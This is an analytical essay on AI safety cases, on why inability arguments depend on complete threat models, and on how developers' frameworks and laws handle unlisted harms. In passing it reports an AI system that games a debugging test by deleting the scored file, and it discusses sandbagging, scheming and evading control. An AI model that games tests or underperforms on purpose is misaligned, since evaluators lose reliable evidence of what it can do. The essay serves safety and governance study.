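# Harms Outside the Threat Model: What AI Inability Arguments Leave Uncovered

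## What does an inability argument claim, and where does the list of harms enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical works write them, often because a regulator will not license the site without one. The practice grew out of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that checking a design against fixed rules gave developers little reason to examine its safety as a whole. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four parts of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

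Safety cases for artificial intelligence are recent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that they now figure in the safety policies of leading AI developers and in two international documents, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities and the International AI Safety Report. In 2024, developers mostly relied on the inability argument, often without spelling it out: the system is safe because, even without safeguards, it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Assessors (the developer's own staff, outside evaluators or regulators) first list the routes to harm, meaning the sequences of steps by which the system, or a person using it, could bring about an unacceptable outcome. Their threat model is the set of actors, routes and targets they have considered. They then test whether the system can carry out the listed routes, so they do not test any route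 that is missing from the threat model.

### The six premises

The inability argument took its present shape in 2024, when Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, sorted the reasons a developer could give for calling an AI system safe into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so under the restrictions the developer has put in place, such as monitoring or isolation. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause great harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers who are at least as credible as human decision-makers. The paper compares these to four reasons to believe that a person will not steal a diamond: he is an infant, he is in jail, he does not steal, or the head of the security service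 says that the diamond is secure.

For the infant's case they give a standard form with six premises:

1. A red team, a group whose job is to think as an attacker would, has identified strategies that users or the AI systems could pursue to cause unacceptable outcomes if nobody restricted the systems at all.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe test tasks chosen so that a system that fails them cannot carry out those strategies.
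3. The AI systems fail the proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned them to succeed, for instance by training them further on human demonstrations.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have at the proxy tasks.
5. The systems will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as the deployment lasts, even as they learn or as people modify them.
6. When it comes to finding ways to bring about such outcomes, the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with the people who use the systems and with the systems themselves.

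One of the paper's examples shows how the first three fit together. The unacceptable outcome is that AI systems acquire destructive power on their own. The strategy is that they survive and copy themselves on the internet at a profit until they have built up significant financial resources. The proxy task is to use a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A system that cannot open the account is unlikely to run a business that pays for its own servers, so a simple, harmless test replaces an experiment that nobody would want to run. But the inference holds only for that strategy. A system could also gain resources without an account if people gave them to it.

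A developer can support the second to fifth premises with expert judgment and with experiments, such as running the tasks, fine-tuning harder, and repeating the tests during deployment. This work covers only strategies that the red team has already found. A missing strategy has no proxy task, and the system's failures at other tasks are evidence about it only so far as they show that the system is weak in general. Any confidence the assessors claim about missing strategies therefore has to rest on the sixth premise, which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge is hard to defend: "Red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors." They ask only that the red team be good enough at finding strategies, compared with those who might act on them.

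To account for human attackers, the assessors would have to identify who these people might be, what resources they have and how strongly they want to cause a catastrophe. For the AI system itself, Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers evaluate its planning ability, reasoning that a poor planner is unlikely to devise a strategy that the red team overlooked. They do not say how poor its planning must be. They also suggest a margin of safety, in which developers show that the system fails even on much easier versions of the dangerous task. This margin works well against gradual improvement in a known approach, for example when somebody writes better scaffolding (software that gives a model tools or organises its work in steps). It works less well against an approach that calls for different skills, because the assessors have only measured how far the system is from succeeding with the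 known one.

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments from capability tests as strong on practicality and on the confidence they could give, but weak on scalability. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on the list, such as the ability to replicate profitably on the internet. Buhl and colleagues likewise expected early safety cases to rest on inability and later ones to need something else. Both forecasts concern systems that have started to pass the tests, but a route to harm that is missing from the list can cause problems earlier, while the system still fails every test.

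Clymer and colleagues also offer a procedural answer, recommending that regulators read a "risk case" by independent experts alongside the developer's safety case. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often omit important threat models and that reviewers may not notice. A risk case adds more people with a motive to find the missing threat models, but it doesn't settle when they can stop looking.

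### Where a worked template assumes that its list is complete

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) applied the general form to one domain, cyberattacks, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their notation makes the assumptions easy to find because whenever they break a claim into parts, they attach a side-claim that the parts cover the whole.

The template starts from the objective that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The next level is a set of risk models, each made up of a threat actor, a means of harm and a target. In the template's example, the actor is a person with no technical expertise, the means is finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the target is critical national infrastructure. Assessors must show that the AI system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. They turn that claim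 into proxy tasks, here two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden string of text. One suite covers discovering vulnerabilities and the other exploiting them. The assessors set a pass mark for each suite by measuring how people of each tier score without help. They then run the evaluation with the AI system working alone, under some human oversight, or as an assistant to human participants. If the scores stay below the apprentice's mark, and the assessors tried hard enough to bring out what the system can do, that risk model counts as answered under the template.

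The side-claims about completeness sit at these points:

| What the template breaks down | Into what | What must be complete | Support that Goemans and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety | Risk domains, such as cyber, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | All major domains are present, and their combined risk is acceptable | Third-party and government assessments, standard hazard analyses |
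| Cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks | The two cover every possible attack | None needed: true by definition |
| Conventional attacks | Risk models | The selection of risk models is justified | Risk modelling by authoritative third parties, outside validation |
| Adequacy of the proxy tasks | Choice of tasks, pass marks | No other aspect matters | None: an assumption |
| Measurement | Evaluation set-ups | The set-ups address the risk model | Expert input |
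| Ways to underestimate the system | Weak testing effort, deliberate underperformance | No other key source of error exists | None: an assumption |

Only the division into conventional and novel attacks is certain to be complete, because "novel" covers every attack that isn't conventional. Goemans and colleagues include no capability tests for novel attacks and rely on monitoring after release. The tests cover conventional attacks, and the list of routes for these enters at the third row. Developers should justify which routes they select and cover at least the easiest risk models, but the justification rests on the judgment of other experts. That judgment is useful, but it is weaker support than it appears if the experts trained in the same field and read the same incident reports, since their lists may then share the same gaps. Goemans and colleagues add a specific defeater, the term in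 this literature for a reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or unsupported. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a route can be well known to some people and still be missing from the developer's list.

They close by asking how assessors could know that they have identified all relevant risk models, and call this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind. No one writing on the method seems to disagree. Buhl and colleagues judge it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario of a general-purpose system one by one. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues, who design cyber evaluations, consider it "often unfeasible" to list all threat models in advance and advise evaluators to keep revising the list. It is therefore bold for a developer to promise, in a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers'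 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations carries substantial risk.

### The argument in symbols

Suppose the assessors have listed n routes to a given harm. Write r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ for the probability that the harm comes about by each of them during the deployment, u for the probability that it comes about by any unlisted route, and R for the total. Then

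R ≤ (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + u

The sign is "at most" because two routes could both lead to harm in the same period, and the sum would then count the event twice. Proxy tasks provide evidence about the terms in the bracket but no direct evidence about u.

Suppose ten listed routes each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the unlisted term u is 1%. The listed routes add up to 0.1%, so the total is at most 1.1%. If assessors then run perfect tests and show that the system cannot complete any of the ten, the bound falls to 1.0%. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment. A developer who adds up only the listed routes would report zero and meet that limit, even though the bound on the true risk is ten times higher than the limit allows. Buhl and colleagues give a much stricter example of an objective, which is less than one chance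 in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. To meet it, a developer would need grounds for putting u below one in ten million.

The 1% is an invented figure, and everything depends on it. If u were one in a million, the tests in the example would remove nearly all the risk and the objection would lapse. The formula gives no help in choosing between these values, but an older piece of work shows how to take u apart. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were writing about asteroid impacts and particle colliders. They pointed out that a calculated probability of disaster is really the probability given that the calculation is sound. With X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument, the full expression is

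P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

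For an inability argument, the relevant flaw is a gap in the list. So u is roughly the chance that the list omits a workable route, multiplied by the chance that someone or something finds that route and uses it to cause harm. If each chance is 10%, u is 1%, as in the example. The first chance depends on the people who wrote the list, and the second depends on the abilities and motives of whoever might exploit the gap. Evidence about either chance is relevant to estimating u.

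Ord and colleagues accepted that doubt about an argument could in general lower the risk as well as raise it, but they noted that when the reported figure is already close to zero, practically any other value is higher. They added that the extra term hardly matters if the sound part of the argument already yields a sizeable risk. For example, ten listed routes at 1% each would make the bracket 10%, and assessors should then focus on those routes. The unlisted term dominates when the tests have gone well, which is when a developer wants to use an inability argument.

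*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a related calculation to the cyber template. Under its "sum of doubts" rule, the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about each of its parts and about the side-claim that joins them. The rule measures confidence in a conclusion, whereas R is a probability of harm, and an incomplete list need not lead to harm. But the two calculations have the same form. If assessors are 95% confident that their list is complete, and the conclusion needs both the list and the tests to be right, then no set of test results can raise their confidence in the conclusion above 95%. Small doubts also add up quickly. For a fragment of the template with seven components, the paper found that 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each component.

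Barrett and colleagues warn against taking such numbers at face value. In an earlier study they cite, 13 of the 19 safety practitioners interviewed had a negative view of quantified confidence and one had a positive view. The inequality is worth writing down because it shows which term a given piece of evidence can change. Barrett and colleagues also offer a checklist for finding defeaters, and one of its examples addresses the missing term by recommending the inclusion of at least one threat that nobody in the literature is talking about.

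### Three ways to be wrong

An inability argument can reach a false conclusion for several reasons, only some of which involve the list of harms. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the assumptions behind capability tests and ask which of them a developer could justify. They name three for tests of an existing model: comprehensive threat modelling, valid proxy tasks, and adequate elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability.

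Threat modelling fails when assessors do not list a route to harm, either because they did not think of it or because they knew of it and left it out. No test then covers that route.

Even when assessors have listed an outcome correctly, a proxy task fails if the system can reach that outcome without the skill the proxy tests. Barnett and Thiergart say that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, and that an unanticipated alternative path means it no longer is. Gekker and colleagues report a small example from a test in which evaluators gave an AI system a debugging task and scored it on whether its output matched the contents of a certain file. The system deleted the file, submitted an empty string and received a nearly perfect score. This shortcut made the system look more able than it was. Outside the test, the same kind of shortcut would mean the system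 had looked less able than it was, because it could fail the debugging test and still get the result.

This second failure threatens some inability arguments more than others. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct evidence, which comes from testing the dangerous action itself, from indirect evidence that the system lacks some skill which assessors assume the action requires. An indirect argument depends on that assumption. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenged Google DeepMind's argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on this point, with examples of severe harm that needed none of the stealth the argument took to be necessary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists an open defeater that AI systems may use strategies with no human analogue, so comparing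 them with humans may understate the risk. It treats this problem as structural for the inability branch of a safety case but less serious for the whole case, because the rest relies on control.

Elicitation fails when a system has a capability and the assessors test for it, but the tests do not bring it out. The prompts may have been poor, or the system may have underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. This problem is serious and widely studied, but it is a different one, because better testing of the same task can fix it. More effort on a listed task will not reveal a route that is not on the list or a path that goes around the task. The two problems can overlap when an elicitation failure involves an unlisted strategy. Goemans and colleagues mention a model that cannot learn a task from the evaluators' demonstrations but succeeds by a strategy they did not think of.

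Barnett and Thiergart argue that whether anyone can justify the first two assumptions depends on whether a person or an AI system is looking for the route. For human misuse, assessors need to find the routes that malicious people would find, and they can hire experts who know the field at least as well as most attackers do. Even so, Barnett and Thiergart say only that sufficient justification "may be obtainable", and they expect difficulty with well-resourced attackers such as states. Assessors have no comparable standard for AI systems that act on their own. Such a system may notice routes that people do not, or exploit a known weakness in an inhuman way that requires no competence at the proxy tasks. For future models, Barnett and Thiergart consider it infeasible to justify a claim that all autonomous risks have been covered, because no method exists to predict when a model will gain the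 ability to use routes that its evaluators overlooked. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate.

The distinction is sound only to a point, because it assumes that the human attacker does the searching and the AI system only helps with the execution. Barnett and Thiergart partly concede this when they add that, for future models, even the misuse case depends on the models having no unexpected capabilities that attackers could discover and use. Clymer and colleagues wrote their sixth premise to cover both users and AI systems. A novice who asks a capable system for ideas can draw on its knowledge as well as his own, so the red team has to be competitive with the two of them together.

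## How complete are the threat models that developers and laws use now?

Outsiders learn about a developer's threat model mainly from its frontier safety framework, a policy in which the company states which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model comes close to posing them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks under commitments that companies began signing at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same commitment but had not published a framework.

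The twelve companies' lists of threat models look similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes each list. Eleven companies name biological or chemical weapons, at least ten name cyberattacks, and six name automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA name manipulation. This agreement is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because the companies read each other's documents. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that it took its rules for choosing domains partly from Meta.

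*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention a practice, and 10% means it barely does. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nine companies monitor two to four risk domains, and most do not explain why they left others out. One criterion is whether the company commits to a process for finding risk domains that nobody has identified yet. Nine companies scored 0% on it, and none scored above 10%. The other three were Amazon and G42, which indicated that red-teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA, which wrote that it may test for "emerging risks".

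Companies did somewhat better on looking for new risks after release, with Meta and Cohere each scoring 50%. Meta can also add new domains to its assessments. But Stelling and colleagues point out that this process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, and a lesser harm may already have happened by then.

These scores reflect what companies' documents say, so they can understate or overstate what the companies do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it, because its framework does not commit to continuing it. xAI released Grok 4 without the model card that its framework had promised. The near-zero scores therefore show that companies have made no public commitment to look for new domains, though some may be looking anyway. The scoring also involved some judgment, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

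Some of the frameworks have since changed. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its own framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind revised its framework while the study was under way, and one change bears directly on completeness. The company had said it would update its safety cases through red-teaming and revisions to its threat models. In the new version, it says it may update the safety cases if monitoring after release makes this necessary.

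### How a domain gets onto a list

OpenAI has the clearest rules for deciding which capabilities to track. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and regular tests, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Harms that it screens out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Harms whose route nobody has worked out |
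| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Harms that nobody knows how to test for, or that outsiders cannot study because the details are secret |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Smaller disasters, such as an attack that kills 500 people |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale, with those actors or at that cost | Harms that the same people could already cause as widely and as cheaply |
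| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Slow harms that society could still correct |

The first criterion admits a domain only after somebody has found at least one route to harm in it. This is a reasonable way to spend a testing budget, since nobody can write a test for a danger they can't describe. Tests for a listed domain may also cover more than the route that got it listed. A broad test of hacking skill, for instance, gives some evidence about attacks the assessors never thought of. The rule leaves the largest gap when a whole domain is missing, because then no test covers anything close to the harm. Google DeepMind's method has the same limit because, as METR quotes it, the company starts from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum capability those paths require.

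The second criterion allows a company to leave out a harm because it is poorly understood. Cohere rejected radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of AI systems replicating themselves, because it found that studies of their likelihood used immature methods and lacked clear threat models. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to a lower tier called "Research Categories", citing both the physical barriers to building a weapon and the fact that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It put autonomous replication in the same tier, saying that the threat models were not yet mature. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these areas, but has not yet set the thresholds that would trigger safeguards. A harm may therefore be missing from a company's main list because it is improbable or because too little is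 known about it, and the difference matters to a regulator who wants to know how large the unlisted risk is.

The "net new" rule can cover a familiar crime if AI enables a new kind of offender to commit it or makes it far cheaper to commit. The rule excludes ordinary harm that AI merely increases.

### Persuasion: off one list and onto another

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. At the "Critical" level of persuasion, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. OpenAI described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

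Version 2 dropped persuasion altogether, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would handle persuasion risks through its usage rules and misuse investigations. It also said that these risks did not fit the criteria for inclusion, but it did not say which criterion they failed. Stelling and colleagues make the same complaint about the categories that OpenAI and Meta exclude in general.

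A political influence campaign probably fails the fifth criterion, since it works slowly and opponents can answer it. The Critical level of 2023 is harder to dismiss on that ground, because a system that could talk almost any guard or official into acting against their own interest might do its damage in an afternoon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, and argued that a developer must still track a risk that needs a response from society. He is right that OpenAI's stated reasons mostly concern politics. Version 2 still covers some of the risk, because OpenAI counts successful social engineering, where an attacker tricks people into giving access, as part of long-range autonomy. But long-range autonomy is a Research Category, so it has no thresholds of its own.

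OpenAI later restored manipulation as a named risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks, along with cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It sets out capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. Without a test for manipulation, a developer in that position cannot make an inability argument about it.

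### What became of the "unknown unknowns"

One of the five key elements of OpenAI's 2023 framework was a continual process for finding and analysing unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Almost no company promises such a process now. OpenAI wrote that its list of tracked categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to extend it. Its Preparedness team had to watch for new categories, make the case for adding them, and report each month to an advisory group, the company's leadership and its board.

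The 2023 document also shows how hard it is to turn such a search into a risk rating. It includes a sample scorecard with a row for "Unknown Unknowns", rated "Low" before and after safeguards. OpenAI stressed that the sample was only an illustration. But for each of the other four rows, it gave examples of tests that might justify the rating, such as hacking contests and phishing trials, and it gave none for "Unknown Unknowns". A developer that searched and found nothing would need to know how likely its search was to find an existing danger before it could call the risk low.

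Version 2 contains neither the phrase nor the workstream. It begins from OpenAI's belief that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. OpenAI says it will review the tracked categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information, and the whole framework at least once a year. The change log lists twelve changes, including a lower priority for safety drills, but omits the end of the workstream. Mowshowitz warned readers at the time not to rely on the log, which he found incomplete.

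OpenAI did look beyond its old list when it chose the five Research Categories. They include sandbagging and undermining safeguards, neither of which was a separate category in 2023. The company also still draws on outside experts and its own research when it decides what to track. But periodic review updates the list when new information arrives, whereas the old workstream required someone to search for new risks. OpenAI may have continued that search without committing to it.

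In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It described stronger monitoring, alignment work and isolation of its research systems, but did not mention a renewed search for categories of risk.

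### Missing routes inside a listed domain

A threat model can cover a domain but omit one of the ways harm could occur in it. In May 2026, METR published a review of an argument from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model.

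METR found that the argument overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it. If the harm comes from AI progressing faster than the safeguards, human researchers working several times faster with a model's help could produce much the same result as a model working alone. Evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace researchers would not rule this out. The assumption about stealth in Google DeepMind's argument left a comparable gap.

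Other companies had thresholds that would cover at least part of this route. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind once set a level at roughly double the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI progress, though it has since removed the number. Comparing published frameworks could therefore have exposed the gap, without anyone having to think of a new way AI might cause harm. Many omissions could probably be found this way, and they are the easiest to fix.

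METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because by then it had results from its own evaluations and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field. Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response.

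### The inability claims that remain

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, which amounts to an inability argument. That argument no longer holds for cybersecurity. In August 2026 the company said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which has a Critical rating, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported.

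OpenAI now relies on arguments other than inability. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that it has introduced safety cases, and it describes overlapping layers of protection that include sandboxes, monitoring and alignment. But under version 2 of its framework, safeguards are sufficient if they deal with "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm, so the standard still depends on a list of known threats and does not cover unknown ones. A general safeguard such as cutting a model off from the internet may also block unlisted routes, but the developer does not have to show that it does.

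Developers still claim inability mainly for the most advanced capabilities, which are rare or have never been seen. Anthropic's argument about automated research was one example. Anthropic also says, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the report on the model's testing), that the model has not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Companies describe this threshold differently. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set its upper level at a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing new weapons. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In both cases, a developer that claims inability is claiming that its model can't help create something nobody has yet specified.

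With a known weapon, assessors can find out which steps are difficult, write questions about those steps and mark the answers. They have no answer sheet for a weapon that does not exist. They also cannot safely build what a model proposes in order to see whether it works. Their evidence has to be indirect, and each kind depends on an assumption:

- **Harmless research problems.** Assessors can set problems whose solutions are recent and unknown to the model. If it fails, it is probably poor at original work in the field. This assumes that a new weapon would need at least as much originality as the test problems, and a small variation on something known might need less.
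- **Trials with experts.** Assessors can compare how experts do on a harmless design task with and without the model. This comes closest to the threshold, which is about helping skilled people. But few such experts exist, and a trial of a few weeks says little about a programme that can work for years.
- **Specialists' judgment.** Experts can read the model's ideas and say whether any is both new and workable. They may reject a sound idea because it is unfamiliar.
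- **The record since release.** If scientists use a model widely and report nothing new, that suggests a limit. METR relied partly on evidence of this sort in its review of Opus 4.6. It arrives only after deployment, and an attacker would not publish a success.

Together these can make a good case about a model that is weak at original science in general. The case weakens as models improve at ordinary research, because assessors must then argue that the dangerous part of the field is harder than the parts the model has mastered. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was already "on the cusp of systems that can do new science".

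Whether a model is judged to be below a threshold also depends heavily on the burden of proof. OpenAI says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that rule, indirect evidence has to be strong enough to exclude the capability. If a developer instead waits for positive signs, the same results can support a finding that the model is below the threshold. The two rules differ most for a weapon that nobody has specified, because evaluators would struggle both to recognise signs of the capability and to rule it out. Readers can learn little from a claim that a model "has not reached" such a threshold unless the developer says which rule it used.

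OpenAI also removed an early warning for this danger in version 2 of its framework. In 2023, a model that enabled an expert to develop any novel threat counted as "High", and OpenAI explained that even a weak novel threat would be a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. In version 2, the High level covers only help for novices with known threats. New threats count only when they are highly dangerous, so a model that helped an expert develop a new but weak threat would no longer cross a threshold for that reason.

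### What the law requires

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other potentially systemic risks from the model, including risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must draw on general research, information from the authorities, and what they know about the model and similar ones, including incidents. They then analyse the listed risks and decide which are systemic.

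The Code also requires open-ended testing as part of model evaluations, to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities and emergent properties. This requirement is firmer than any that Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks. But the testing is part of assessing each systemic risk that the signatory has already identified. A company could therefore comply by doing open-ended tests of cyber offence, for example, without ever looking for a fifth domain of risk. A later section discusses how much such testing can reveal.

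A fifth domain should come from the open part of the duty to identify risks. OpenAI's published summary of its compliance lists only the four risks that the Code prescribes. The company may have searched thoroughly and found no others, but the summary describes the search only in general terms, as a holistic process with outside feedback, so a reader cannot tell how thorough it was.

California's Senate Bill 53 works from a closed definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of one of these kinds:

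- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition sets a much lower bar than OpenAI's. Fifty deaths is far below the thousands that version 2 requires, and $1 billion is less than a hundredth of "hundreds of billions". The definition is also broad in places, since a model could evade control in many ways. But it does not include manipulation or damage that builds up over many small incidents.

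The law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. It also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Promising to search for unlisted harms would therefore expose a company to a penalty for searching badly, a risk it could avoid by leaving out the promise.

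## How often have expert lists of hazards missed what later happened?

Nuclear engineers, aircraft makers and hospitals listed hazards long before AI developers did, and researchers have compared some of those lists with what later went wrong. These comparisons are relevant to the unlisted term u, which depends partly on how often careful experts leave out a workable route to harm.

### An entry for everything else

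Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of scenarios. For each one, the analyst states what could happen, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. With s for the scenario, p for its probability and x for the damage, the risk from N scenarios is

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick were writing after critics had attacked the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of nuclear power. The critics argued that the real number of scenarios is infinite, so any list is incomplete and nobody should trust the result. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that lists are incomplete but not that nobody should build reactors. The alternatives to reactors also carry unlisted risks, so an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to prefer one choice over another.

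That reply works for choosing between options. It helps less with an inability argument, which usually compares one system with a fixed limit, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to the limit too, since they thought a risk was acceptable only in return for some benefit.

Kaplan and Garrick dealt with incomplete lists by adding one more scenario, s_{N+1}, for everything not otherwise on the list, which makes the list complete by definition. They admitted that this looks like a trick, but they thought it replaced an emotional question with one that analysts could answer, namely what probability to assign to the "other" category.

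For an ordinary scenario, such as a turbine shutting down unexpectedly, Kaplan and Garrick combined three kinds of evidence: general knowledge of the design, the plant's own history, and the history of similar plants. For the "other" category, the histories always show zero occurrences, because analysts add a scenario to the list once it has happened. Kaplan and Garrick treated this record as evidence like any other and used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much it should change their estimate.

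Suppose that unlisted scenarios occur at a constant but unknown rate φ per year, and that similar plants have run for a total of T years without one. The probability of seeing none in that time is e^(−φT). If the analyst initially treats every value of φ as equally plausible, this record implies a 95% probability that φ is below about 3/T.

The same arithmetic applies to AI if one counts deployments instead of years. A developer would need about 300 similar deployments without a catastrophe to put the chance per deployment below 1%, and about 3,000 to put it below 0.1%. No developer has such a record for its most capable models, and the older models that could have one are less capable than the model under assessment. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the analyst's initial beliefs.

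The zero in the record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an industry has had six accidents in 10,000 plant-years, each of a kind nobody had listed, and analysts then add all six to the list, the "other" category again shows no occurrences. The formula would now give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 per year, half the rate at which unlisted accidents actually occurred. The remaining gaps may well be smaller than before, but the zero can't show this, because the analysts removed every surprise from the category after it happened. It is better to check whether each past accident was on the list at the time.

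Each entry needs a value for damage (x) as well as likelihood (p). Kaplan and Garrick explained how to estimate how often the "other" category would occur but not how bad it would be, and assessing catastrophic risk requires both.

### How nuclear regulators treat what is missing

Nuclear analysts call this problem completeness uncertainty. Plant operators carry out probabilistic risk assessments, which combine the failure rates of equipment and people to estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged. Completeness uncertainty comes from sources of risk that the assessment leaves out. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles it, and distinguishes omissions that the operator knows about from those that nobody has recognised.

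An operator may know, for example, that its model omits earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. It may have left out ageing equipment because experts don't agree on how to model it. The operator must then extend the model or show that the omission doesn't matter. A bounding analysis can show this if even the worst credible outcome would have a negligible effect on the total. If the operator can't justify an omission, the Commission's staff will probably reject the application.

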